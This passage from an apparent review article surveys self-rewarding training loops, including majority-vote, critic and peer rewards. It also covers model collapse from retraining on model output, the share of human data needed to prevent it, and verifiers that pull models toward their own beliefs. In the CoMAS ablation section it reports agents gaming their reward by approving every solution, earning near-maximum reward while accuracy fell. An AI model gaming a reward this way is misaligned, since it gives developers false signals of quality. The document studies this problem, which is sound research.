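Shafayat and colleagues proposed stopping training early and choosing the order of the training problems. In a closed loop, agreement can keep rising while accuracy falls, so the developer needs at least a few questions with known answers to tell when to stop. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on a small set of questions avoided collapse, even when the answers the model initially favoured were all wrong. That makes the method more suitable for adapting a model to a narrow task than for training it indefinitely.

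Other remedies change how much a vote counts. Wang and colleagues made the updates more cautious when the vote was close and discouraged the model from abandoning answers it had once given unanimously. The small Qwen model then rose to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions. Their method matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 runs, though two runs still collapsed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer as correct only when it meets strict criteria for consensus. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards the minority answers, one of which may be right.

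These changes mostly help with close votes. A strict threshold would reject the wrong answer to question B at first, when it has 45% of the votes, but would easily pass an error that the model already gives 86% of the time. The safeguard against changing a unanimous answer would even protect that error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a tool to verify answers, which adds evidence that the votes don't contain.

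### Spreading the votes over several models

When one model's most common result is wrong, a different model's might be right. Yuan and colleagues tested this with four models from different developers, using a method called RLCCF (reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback). Each model writes 16 answers to a question. Each answer counts as a vote, weighted by the model's self-consistency, which is the share of its answers that give its most common result. The result with the highest weighted vote becomes the label for all four models, and every answer that matches it receives a reward of 1.

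They trained on the 700 mathematics problems without answers and tested on four mathematics benchmarks with known answers. The models' average accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.1%. (The paper's headline figure of 16.72% is a relative gain.) Most of the gain didn't require a group, since training each model alone by majority vote, with the same total number of votes, reached 35.2%.

Pooling made more difference to the models' joint accuracy. Before training, a majority vote of all four was right 48.7% of the time. This rose to 50.9% after RLCCF but fell to 48.1% after separate training, even though each model had improved on its own.

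Yuan and colleagues explain the benefit of pooling with a calculation that assumes the models' biases are independent and average out to zero. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured make this assumption doubtful. Giving more influence to self-consistent models has a related weakness. It made sense on MATH-500, where self-consistency correlated strongly with accuracy (0.89 to 0.99). But on a question where the models share an error, it would give the most influence to the model that repeats the error most reliably.

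### Paying models to find faults

Another idea is to reward criticism as well as answers. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, had several agents, here copies of a language model that each take a role, work on a question. One writes a solution, one looks for faults in it, and one gives the solution a score from 1 to 3 after reading the criticism. The rewards are:

solver's reward = (score − 1) / 2

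critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

A score of 3 gives all the reward to the solver, 1 gives it all to the critic, and 2 splits it equally. The scorer's only reward signal is a penalty for unreadable scores, so it has no direct incentive to favour either side.

The training tasks were 2,000 problems in mathematics, programming and science, and all seven tests had known answers. When the trained agents answered alone, they gained between 0.67 and 2.20 points per test. These gains are small; the 1.4-point gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, amounts to seven more correct answers out of 500. The largest gain, 19.8 points on the same problems, came when agents worked together through a framework called AutoGen. But using AutoGen had reduced the untrained model's accuracy from 84.0% to 52.6%, and training only brought it back to 72.4%.

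Xue and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the separate scorer, the critics judged the solutions directly and earned rewards for agreeing with one another. Average reward climbed from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1.0, because the agents learned to approve every solution. When they removed the critics instead, reward fell as the agents became stricter judges. Both versions ended up less accurate than the untrained model, even though the first earned close to the maximum reward.

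The full system avoided these outcomes by making one agent's gain another's loss. This prevents the solver and critic from both gaining reward by approving everything, but it doesn't make the scores accurate, because their rewards add up to 1 even when the scorer is wrong. In the bridge example, a scorer that has learned the date 1912 would give the correct article a 1 and give the critic the full reward for a false objection.

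Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, instead pay a critic when the criticized answer improves. Their method, CoNL, uses four copies of one model with different instructions, such as to be a sceptic or to check every step. Each copy answers the question, ranks the answers without seeing the others' rankings, and writes criticisms. The copies then revise their answers and rank them again. A statistical model turns each set of rankings into a quality score for every answer, and the critic earns:

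critic's reward = sum of max(0, final score − initial score) over the answers it criticized

In one of the paper's examples, a critic found a counting error, the other agent fixed it, and that agent's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic received a reward of 0.28. Agents also earn reward for answers that rank highly at the end and for final rankings that match the majority's. They earn nothing for the first ranking, because an agent could otherwise profit by rating answers low at first so that they appear to improve later.

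CoNL raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 60.0% to 76.5% on AIME 2024 and from 70.5% to 87.1% on DeepMath, another mathematics set. The same conversation with a majority-vote reward reached 69.8% and 78.8%. On DeepMath, criticism led agents to correct 82.4% of initially wrong answers and abandon 3.1% of initially right ones. On the harder AIME 2025, the figures were 41.2% and 9.4%. Both results are much better than those from the blind judge's comments in Kumar and colleagues' revision tests. The paper is still marked as work in progress, and it contradicts itself on one programming score, which the text reports as higher than the majority-vote method's and the results table shows as slightly lower.

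Sui and Hooi designed CoNL for tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and ethical reasoning. But they report only tests with known answers, and the training questions came from the same benchmarks. The experiments show that the reward can improve performance in mathematics without access to the answer key, but not that it can improve open-ended work such as essays.

The critic's reward can also go wrong when the agents share an error. Suppose a critic persuades the writer of a correct article about a bridge to change its opening year from 1921 to 1912, and the other agents prefer the new version. If the article's score rises from 0.43 to 0.71, the critic earns the same 0.28 as for the counting error. Sui and Hooi reply that a writer can defend a correct answer and that the other agents will recognize a bad criticism, though they say the method depends on starting with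 models whose collective judgement already correlates with quality. Their reply is plausible for a counting error, because any agent can count again, but the agents can't find out when the bridge opened by rereading the article.

### When peer reward adds accuracy

Peer reward can raise average accuracy and make some wrong answers more frequent in the same training run. Suppose a test has 100 questions like A and 100 like B, and the model learns each question separately. Before training, average accuracy is 42.5%, and the most common answer to each question gets half of the votes on average. After ten updates, accuracy is about 50%, and the most common answer gets 98% of the votes. A benchmark would show the gain in accuracy, even though the model would now give the same wrong answer nearly every time on half of the questions.

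In this simple model, long training raises average accuracy if the share of questions on which the right answer leads exceeds the starting accuracy. Here that share is 50% and the starting accuracy is 42.5%. If only 40 of the 200 questions were like A, the share would be 20% and the starting accuracy 35%. Accuracy would then fall to about 21% after ten updates, while agreement would still reach 98%.

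Mathematics suits this kind of training well. A capable model's right answers tend to be the same number while its mistakes differ, and a program can quickly check whether two answers match. Agents can also find many mistakes by reworking the problem. An article about a bridge has few of these advantages. A program can't easily count votes among 64 differently worded articles, so an AI judge would have to decide which ones agree, and errors repeated across articles would still receive votes.

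Agreement can still be useful on factual questions that the models mostly get right. On other factual questions, peer reward adds confidence and removes the disagreement that might have warned a reader. In the bridge example, 60% of the generator's first articles gave the wrong date, so the other 40% were a sign that something needed checking. Ten rounds of majority-vote reward with the same factor of 1.5 would reduce that 40% to about 1%.

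## What retraining on model output does, and how much human-written data prevents it

An AI judge or a vote changes the pool by favouring some claims over others, but retraining on finite samples can change it without favouring any. The effect is easiest to see with numbers instead of text.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A Gaussian, or bell curve, is described by its mean, which is its centre, and its variance, which is the average squared distance from that centre. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a Gaussian, fits a new Gaussian to them, draws 100 numbers from the new one, and so on. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the sample most probable. For a Gaussian, the fitted mean is the sample's average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from that average.

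The variance comes out slightly too small on average, because a sample's own average lies closer to its points than the true mean does. With n numbers per sample, the expected variance after g generations is:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^g × original variance

For n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, so about 37% is left after 100 generations (0.99^100 = 0.37). A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and in half of the runs less than about 13% is left. A common correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant. The median still falls to about 36% after 100 generations, and with enough generations the variance in every run shrinks towards zero.

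The mean moves too. Each sample's average differs slightly from the current mean, and the next generation takes that average as its new mean. After 100 generations the mean has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The final model produces numbers that are close together but centred on the wrong value.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat retraining as a random walk in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. The sample size sets the length of each step, and the fitting method can push the walk in one direction. They prove that, under mild conditions, the sample has to grow with each generation to prevent collapse. In the Gaussian example, doubling the sample each generation would limit the total expected loss of variance to about 2%.

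*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that a few averages of the data determine completely. When such a model is repeatedly trained by maximum likelihood on only its own output, it always collapses. One example is a model that records how often each possible outcome occurred. An outcome missing from one sample can never come back, so eventually only one remains. The chance that a given outcome is the one that remains equals its share at the start.

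For the bridge with two dates in circulation, 1912 (wrong) and 1921 (right), the false share stays at 60% without a judge, as stated earlier, but only on average across many loops. In a single loop with 100 articles per round, retraining alone changes the share at random until every article gives the same date. This takes about 135 rounds on average, according to a standard formula for how gene variants die out in a population. The remaining date is 1912 in 60% of such loops and 1921 in 40%.

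### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained each version of a language model on text generated by the previous one and found that the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare content, disappeared. They called the defects irreversible. The tails also disappeared in two simpler kinds of generative model, variational autoencoders and mixtures of Gaussians.

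Finite samples are only one cause of collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list two others that accumulate over generations: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and training may not find the best approximation the model can represent. The Gaussian example collapses even though its model has the right shape and the fit is exact.

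The *Nature* result is now mainly of historical interest, because the training loop it made famous discards most older data each time. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed what developers have disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi families and found that successive versions reused some earlier datasets and added new web text. Disclosure has become rare since 2023, so these findings describe older models better than current ones. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, nobody has yet seen model collapse in a deployed system.

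### Keeping the old data

Researchers call it replacement when each model trains only on the latest model output, and accumulation when each model trains on that output plus all earlier data, including the original human-written data.

Take the task of estimating an average. In every round the current estimate generates a new batch of numbers, and the batch's average equals that estimate plus a random error with variance V. Under replacement, the batch's average becomes the next estimate, so each round adds V, and after 100 batches the variance of the estimate is 100V. Under accumulation, the batch in round t is only one of t equal batches. Its error enters with a weight of 1/t and adds V/t². The total is:

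variance = V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error grows in every round but stays below a fixed limit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) identified this constant for a broad group of statistical models. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) later derived the exact variance for averages of almost any distribution. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), measured test error also rose with each generation when new data replaced the old, and leveled off when the data accumulated.

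The limit holds even though human-written data becomes a negligible share of the pool. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing meanings of "model collapse", notes that the human share falls to zero after one generation under replacement, but declines gradually towards zero under accumulation. After 100 equal batches, only 1% of the pool is human-written, yet the variance is 1.63V, compared with 100V under replacement.

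This assumes that the developer keeps the original data, that the model is reasonably well behaved, and, in some versions of the result, that the amount of synthetic data added per round doesn't keep growing. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that maximum likelihood avoids collapse under accumulation if it meets technical conditions much like those in standard statistical theory. They also built examples that violate some of these conditions and collapse arbitrarily fast, even with the original data still in the training set. Nobody has shown that a large language model satisfies the conditions.

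A bounded error is also a modest result. In the averaging task, a learner that used only the first, human-written batch would have a variance of V, so adding the later batches made the estimate worse. But the learner can't choose to use only that batch if it doesn't know which one people wrote.

Vu and colleagues think real training is closest to a third practice, accumulate-and-subsample, in which the archive keeps growing but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of it. If the sample is random, human-written data becomes as scarce in it as in the archive, so a developer who wants to keep that data in the sample has to reserve space for it.

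### How much human-written data is enough

In the loops described so far, people supply text only at the start. Most real loops also receive new human writing, and researchers disagree widely about how much is needed.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a loop in which each round adds a batch of new text, a fixed share h of it human-written and the rest from the latest model. All the older text stays. They proved that the model's distance from the human distribution after t rounds is at most:

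distance ≤ C × t^(−min(p, h))

C is a constant, and p describes how fast the same model would learn from human text alone, with its distance shrinking as n^(−p) for n samples. The smaller of h and p determines the rate of learning. Synthetic text doesn't slow that rate if h is above p, but the shortage of human text does if h is below p. Wang and colleagues call the change at h = p a phase transition, and report that experiments with image generators and language models agreed with the theory.

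For an average, p is one half, so a learner with clean data needs four times as many rounds to halve its error. With 25% human text it needs 16 times as many, and with 10% it needs 1,024 times as many. Amin and colleagues calculated the exponents exactly for this task and got the same values, with the slowdown starting above 50% synthetic data. A model that learns slowly even on clean data needs less human text to keep its usual pace. If p were 0.1, any share above 10% would be enough. In theory, any constant share of human text is eventually enough, but a small share may take too many rounds to be practical.

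Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict this, because they found that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They analysed regression, the task of predicting a number from other numbers. Part of the training data follows the true rule and part follows a somewhat different, synthetic rule. With ever more data, the ordinary sources of error disappear, but one term remains:

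remaining error ≈ s² × D

Here s is the synthetic share and D measures the squared difference between the two rules. A model fitted to the mixture ends up a fraction s of the way from the true rule to the synthetic one, and squaring that displacement gives the error. At 1% synthetic data the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of D, and at 10% it is one hundredth. The paper calls these small errors collapse because larger training sets no longer reduce them, which matters to developers who rely on more data to improve their models. Experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, on simple stories supported the theory. Poor synthetic data generally harmed larger models more, though the theory predicts that this may reverse beyond a certain size.

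The two papers differ mainly in whether the source of synthetic text changes. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the rule that generates it fixed, so its error never goes away. In Wang and colleagues' loop, the latest model writes the synthetic text, so the text improves as human data improves the model. Training on old web pages written by a bad chatbot resembles the first case, while a developer who regenerates training text with every new model is closer to the second.

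### Sampling temperature and the human share

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest requirement. Its loop also accumulates human and synthetic text, but it includes temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At temperature T, the model raises each probability it has learned to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model has learned 1912 with a probability of 60% and one other date with 40%, at T = 0.5 it would write 1912 in 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of its articles. A low temperature can therefore make a common error more common even without a judge. Xie and Hu note that it also removes rare text from the next training set.

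For long runs, Marchi and colleagues describe the loop with an equation. Leaving out training errors, and writing μ for the number of human texts per synthetic text, it is:

rate of change = (share written − share learned) + μ × (human share − share learned)

All three shares refer to the same claim. In a hypothetical example, the model starts at 60% for 1912, the temperature is 0.5, and 10% of new human-written articles give the wrong date.

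| New human articles per 100 model articles | Long-run false share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | about 91% |
| 25 | about 2% |
| 100 | about 5% |

With 18 or fewer human articles per 100, low temperature strengthens the error faster than the human text corrects it. With 19 or more, the correct date, 1921, becomes more common than the false one. Low temperature then strengthens the correct date, which is why the false share can fall below the 10% in the human text. A loop that started with more errors would need more human articles, but 25 per 100 would be enough from any starting point.

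In this example, the theorem in *Preventing Model Collapse* would require over 400 human articles for each model article to guarantee stability. Much smaller amounts may also work, although the abstract refers to the minimum human data required. At a temperature of 1 with no training error, the equation leads to the human distribution for any μ above zero.

The theorem improves on earlier work by using a better measure of distance. Earlier work used Euclidean distance, which can make two distributions over many outcomes look close even if they have no outcome in common. If one distribution is spread evenly over half of 10,000 outcomes and the other over the other half, their Euclidean distance is only 0.02, while their Fisher-Rao distance, which is designed for probabilities, is at its maximum. Under the Fisher-Rao distance, the ratio the theorem requires grows faster than the number of outcomes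 to the power 2.5 if the error is to shrink as outcomes are added. A language has so many possible sentences that no developer could meet this requirement, so it is more useful as a warning about the old bound than as a target.

### One outside item per round

At the other extreme, Jangjoo and colleagues showed that one outside data point per round can be enough to prevent collapse, however many synthetic points the model adds. In their loop, each round's data replace the previous round's, and the model is refitted by maximum likelihood. They checked the result in simulations of the Ising model, a standard physics model of many two-way switches, and of the Poisson distribution, which describes counts.

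The single human data point per round prevents a permanent loss of variety, but most articles can still be wrong in some rounds. Suppose that each round of the bridge loop contains 1,000 model-written articles and one human-written article, that 10% of human-written articles give the wrong date, and that the temperature is 1. The paper's formula implies that the share of articles with the wrong date averages 10% in the long run, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. In about 5% of rounds, more than half of the articles would give the wrong date. With ten human-written articles per round, the standard deviation falls to about 7 points, and the wrong date almost never appears in a majority of articles.

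Recovery is also slow. If the loop starts at 60%, one human article among 1,000 halves the expected distance from 10% about every 693 rounds. With one human article and a million model-written ones per round, halving it takes about 693,000 rounds. Adding more model-written articles greatly slows recovery but doesn't change the level the loop eventually reaches.

News coverage of the result left out some of these conditions. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but in the paper the outcome depends on the model and the outside data. Live Science described adding a single human-made point to the training data but did not mention that each retraining needs a new one. The researchers caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.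 King's College London reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and the group plans to test larger models.

Jangjoo and colleagues also prevented collapse in the Ising model without outside data, by using a prior, a built-in preference for moderate parameter values. The prior keeps the outputs varied but adds no information about the world, such as when the bridge opened.

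### Why the answers differ

| Source | What counts as failure | Older data | Human-written data that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* | Error keeps growing | Kept | The original batch |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | More data stops reducing error | One mixed dataset | Nearly all of the data |
| Wang and colleagues | The model doesn't approach the human distribution | Kept | Any constant share, though a small one works slowly |
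| Marchi and colleagues | The model doesn't settle near an equilibrium set by human data | Kept | A ratio that rises steeply with the number of outcomes |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | Variety disappears | Discarded | One item per round |

Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In the averaging task, after 100 equal batches of which only the first is human-written, the variance is 1.63V, and it will never pass 1.645V however many batches are added. This is not collapse by the standard of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, because the error is bounded, but it is by Dohmatob and colleagues' standard, because more data no longer helps. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, compare a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Here, the model trained on natural data would have a variance of V/100. The loop's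 variance is about 163 times higher, so it has clearly collapsed by their standard.

The rest comes from differences in the set-ups. An old batch of human-written text limits the damage only if later models still train on it, so replacing the data each generation requires new human text to keep the error bounded, while accumulating it does not. The model class also matters. One item can stabilize a model with a handful of parameters, because every parameter responds to it, but an article about one bridge gives a language model no information about most other bridges. For a factual claim, the relevant quantity is probably the amount of human text about that claim. A pool that is 30% human-written may contain no human-written article about an obscure subject.

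### Models that learn from one another

A loop can also run through several companies. Vu and colleagues analysed a group of developers who each have some private data, share a public dataset, and retrain on a mixture of their initial data and the group's combined output. Their theory covers regression, and they also ran experiments with language models.

They found that a model can learn something from another model's text that was missing from its own training data, such as a type of mathematics problem that only one company had collected. Under some conditions, models with gaps in their initial data can completely lose the bias those gaps caused. The drawback is that the models also become more alike on the tasks they share. Their private datasets already overlap, since Vu and colleagues found that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba had all used parts of Common Crawl.

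The benefit depends on what the private data contains. In the analysis of bias, all the initial data follows the same true rule, and the developers have different parts of that data. A company whose private data included the town archive could spread the date 1921 to the others through its articles, but a company whose data included the page with 1912 could spread that date in the same way.

Wu and colleagues draw each model or data source as a point, with an arrow from it to each model that learns from it. A source that never updates, such as a collection of human text or a frozen model, counts as stable. A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Collapse affects any model that receives data from an unstable one, directly or through other models.

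One of their diagrams has six points, two of which are stable sources. The third point learns from both sources and doesn't collapse. The sixth learns only from the third, so its access to the stable sources is indirect, but it doesn't collapse either. The fourth learns only from itself and collapses. The fifth learns from a stable source but still collapses, because it also keeps receiving data from the fourth.

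This result concerns whether errors stay bounded over endless rounds, and it assumes every model is meant to estimate the same population. A loop can be stable in this sense and still get details wrong. If a frozen model learned the wrong date, 1912, it will keep producing that date at a steady rate forever, and every downstream model can repeat it without collapsing.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds weights to the arrows and lets each model have its own real data. Each model has an amplification factor, which measures how much a small disturbance in the incoming synthetic data changes the retrained model. The factor rises with the weight the model gives to synthetic data. If two models learn synthetic text only from each other, the system is stable when the geometric mean of their factors is below 1. With factors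 of 1.5 and 0.5, the mean is about 0.87, so disturbances die out, even though the first model would fail the test if it learned from its own output. With factors of 1.5 and 0.8, the mean is about 1.10 and the guarantee no longer applies.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still be stable. It also covers only small disturbances around a state where the models have stopped changing, and that state generally differs from what each model would have learned from its own real data. Exchanging synthetic text makes the models more alike, and how much depends on which models learn from which. Wei and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and small images, so it is unclear how well it describes companies whose language models learn from one another's web pages.

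### Distance from human text and distance from the truth

Almost all of these results measure how far a model has moved from a data distribution, usually that of human text. For factual claims, this measure can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose the correct date for the bridge is 1921, but 60% of human-written articles about it say 1912 and the rest say 1921. A model that always writes 1912 differs from the human distribution by 40 percentage points, while one that always writes the correct date differs by 60. A model that matched the human distribution exactly would get a perfect score but give the wrong date 60% of the time.

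In the second half of their paper, Amin and colleagues come closer to the question of truth by studying examples that each have a correct yes-or-no label. In every round, some of the new labels come from the previous model and the rest are correct, but the learner doesn't know which are which. The standard method picks the rule that best fits all the accumulated labels. Amin and colleagues constructed a simple case in which this method's error stops falling when more than half of the new labels come from the model.

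The bridge example roughly shows why one half matters. Suppose a model always gives the most common date in its training data, which at first is 1912. If the model writes 60% of the new articles and people write the other 40% with the right date, 1921, then 1912 always stays the most common date. If the model writes only 40% and people write 60%, 1921 eventually overtakes 1912.

That failure is specific to the method. Amin and colleagues also designed two algorithms whose error, in theory, falls to zero as long as some of the data is not synthetic, although they ignored how much computation the algorithms would need. Both algorithms rely on new outside labels that are always correct. People and archives are not that reliable, and filtering the model's text before retraining again makes the result depend on what the judge believes.

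Wang and colleagues proved that when the human data has a constant bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution at the same rate as it would have converged to the true one without the bias. Correcting the human data over time can remove the bias, but adding more data with the same bias can't. If 60% of new human-written articles copied 1912 from the old web page, raising the human share would only bring the model to that 60% sooner.

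## Why a loop that keeps only approved content settles on the judge's beliefs

Most of the loops in the previous section retrain on everything the model writes. Developers usually discard some of it first, using a verifier that accepts or rejects content. The verifier can be a person, a program such as a test that runs a piece of code, or a model such as an AI judge. Errors drift at random in unfiltered retraining, but a verifier pushes them in a consistent direction. Over many rounds, the verifier's standard for a right answer can influence the model more than the human-written data that the loop started with.

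### A filter that moves an average

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y by multiplying each of several inputs x by a weight and adding up the results. The true weights are θ*. The verifier has its own idea of the weights, θc, and accepts an example if y is close enough to its own prediction:

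|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

Here r is the verifier's tolerance, ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, and σc allows for ordinary noise. The verifier answers only yes or no. Its bias is the distance between θc and θ*, which the paper assumes is no larger than r. In each round, the current model generates examples, the verifier filters them, and the next model learns only from the accepted ones. Only the first model trains on the human-written data.

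The paper's appendix treats the simplest case, estimating an average. Suppose, hypothetically, that the true average is 10, the numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts anything between 9 and 12. The first model has seen little data and has an average of 9. About half of the numbers it generates are below 9, so the verifier rejects them. The accepted ones average 9.79, which becomes the next model's average. With enough accepted numbers for chance to have no effect, the loop continues like this:

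| Round | Model's average | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9.79 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 10.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 10.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

The model's average passes the true value in the second round and settles at 10.5, the midpoint of the verifier's interval. When the average is 10, the lower limit is one standard deviation away and the upper limit is two, so the verifier rejects more low numbers than high ones and the accepted numbers average more than 10. Rejections on the two sides balance only when the average is at the midpoint, so a model that started at exactly 10 would also end up at 10.5.

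Yi and colleagues proved that each round shrinks the expected squared distance from the midpoint by at least a constant factor, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. In regression, the model converges to θc in the same way. A stricter judge makes the loop converge faster, but to the same point. The intervals 8–13, 9–12 and 10–11 all have the midpoint 10.5, and near it each round removes about 9%, 45% and 92% of the remaining distance. If the judge sets only an upper limit, the average never settles and keeps reaching new lows.

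### Early gains and later losses

The table's good second round has a general explanation. Filtering reduces variance, because the verifier rejects numbers far from its interval, but it adds bias if the interval is off-centre. Leaving out one small term, the expected squared errors before and after one round are:

before = σ²/n₀

after ≈ σ² × (m₂/n₁ + m₁² + m₂²/n₀)

The first model learns from n₀ human-written numbers, and the second learns from n₁ accepted numbers. The standard deviation is σ, m₂ is the fraction of the variance that survives the filter, and m₁ is how far the filter shifts the average, in standard deviations, when the model starts at the truth.

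A verifier that improves a weak model can harm a strong one. In a hypothetical case with σ = 1, m₂ = 0.5, m₁ = 0.05 and a very large n₁, the error of a model that learned from 100 human-written numbers falls from 0.010 to 0.005. The error of one that learned from 1,000 rises from 0.0010 to about 0.0028. The shift adds 0.0025 to the error in both cases, but the second model had much less error to remove.

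Yi and colleagues' simulations matched the theory. For a model with eight weights, with 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones, one round of filtered retraining helped when the verifier's bias was small and hurt when it was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the model converged to the verifier's weights instead of the true ones, and it converged faster when the verifier was stricter. With an unbiased verifier, filtered retraining consistently beat unfiltered retraining.

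They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. A second network, called a verifier, scored each generated image for realism, and the generator retrained on the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator had an FID of 21.17. FID measures distance from real images, so lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Retraining without a filter made the images much worse. But the strongest verifier had learned from 60,000 real images, so it gave the generator information from images the generator had never seen. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse.

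The language test used SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters, to summarize news articles. A program scored each summary by its word overlap with a human-written one and kept the top 12.5%. Over 15 rounds, the filtered model improved and then levelled off, while the unfiltered one stayed near its starting score. Because the verifier had the right answers, the test supports the gains from filtering but can't show convergence to a false belief, which Yi and colleagues demonstrated only in simulated regression.

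### Keeping the preferred answer

Some verifiers choose among several outputs instead of accepting or rejecting each one. The image service Midjourney shows its users four pictures for a prompt, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the ones they choose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed retraining on such choices. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the chance of choosing it from K outputs is proportional to e^r(x). When K is large, the update is:

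new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

Suppose the generator in the bridge example gives three answers: 1912 (wrong), 1921 (right) and "the sources disagree". An AI judge scores definite answers higher and has learned the wrong date, so the hypothetical values of e^r are 1.5 for 1912, 1.0 for 1921 and 0.5 for "the sources disagree".

| Rounds | 1912 | 1921 | "The sources disagree" | Average e^r |
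|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 32% | 53% | 16% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 56% | 41% | 3% | 1.26 |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 0.5% | 1.37 |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% | 1.48 |

The right date becomes slightly more common in the first round, because its reward is above the average, and then less common as the average rises. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected value of e^r rises in every round by an amount that depends on the variance of e^r, and that the loop eventually keeps only the outputs with the highest reward. They also found that, with large K, t rounds of retraining on chosen outputs have the same result as RLHF with a weight of 1/t on its usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The equivalent penalty therefore gets weaker with each round.

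Including human-written data in the training limits this effect. If half of each round's training data were human-written text with the original mix of answers, the example would settle at about 33% for 1912, 47% for 1921 and 20% for the third answer. The wrong date would no longer take over, but it would stay well above its 20% share in the human text. Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee that the model stays near the human distribution applies only when the chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, which is less than a quarter when there are four pictures to choose from.

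They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and retrained on 2,500 chosen by an image classifier. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model's output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it picked, the classes still became increasingly unequal, even though the reward didn't specify a class. Mixing in real images kept the classes about equal. A judge that rewards text according to its own confidence could similarly favour some subjects by accident.

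Choices can also be deliberately misleading. In experiments on the same photographs, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model from such choices.

### How weak the outside signal can be

A more hopeful result comes from Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*. They proved that a loop can approach perfect accuracy even if most of the answers it gets from outside are wrong. Each round works as follows:

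1. The model writes k answers to each question.
2. A checker keeps the correct ones.
3. Questions without a correct answer go to an outside source, such as human workers, which gets at least a fraction β of them right. Nobody checks which ones.
4. The model trains on the kept answers, the outside answers and all the earlier data.

With one natural setting of the method, the number of rounds needed to bring the error down to ε is at most about:

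ln(2/ε)/β + 2/β + 1

If only 10% of the outside answers are right, 74 rounds are enough to reach 99% accuracy. With 7,000 questions, the model would have to write about 175 answers per question in each round.

The proof works because the checker never makes a mistake. Once a correct outside answer enters the training data, the model sometimes repeats it, and the checker keeps it while rejecting the model's wrong answers. Amin and colleagues therefore show that a weak source of outside answers is enough when verification is perfect, and they leave imperfect filters to later research. They also assume that the source keeps getting a fraction β right as the remaining questions become harder, an assumption they acknowledge might fail.

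In their experiments, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, solved 21.9% of the GSM8K test problems in school mathematics. Five rounds of retraining on all its answers lowered the score to 15.3%. Retraining on only the correct answers raised it to 37.1%, and adding answers to the hardest questions from a weak outside source raised it to 44.6%. That source was the original version of the same model, sampled many times, and the researchers used the answer key to choose which of its answers to add. On programming problems, the extra answers made little difference to the test score.

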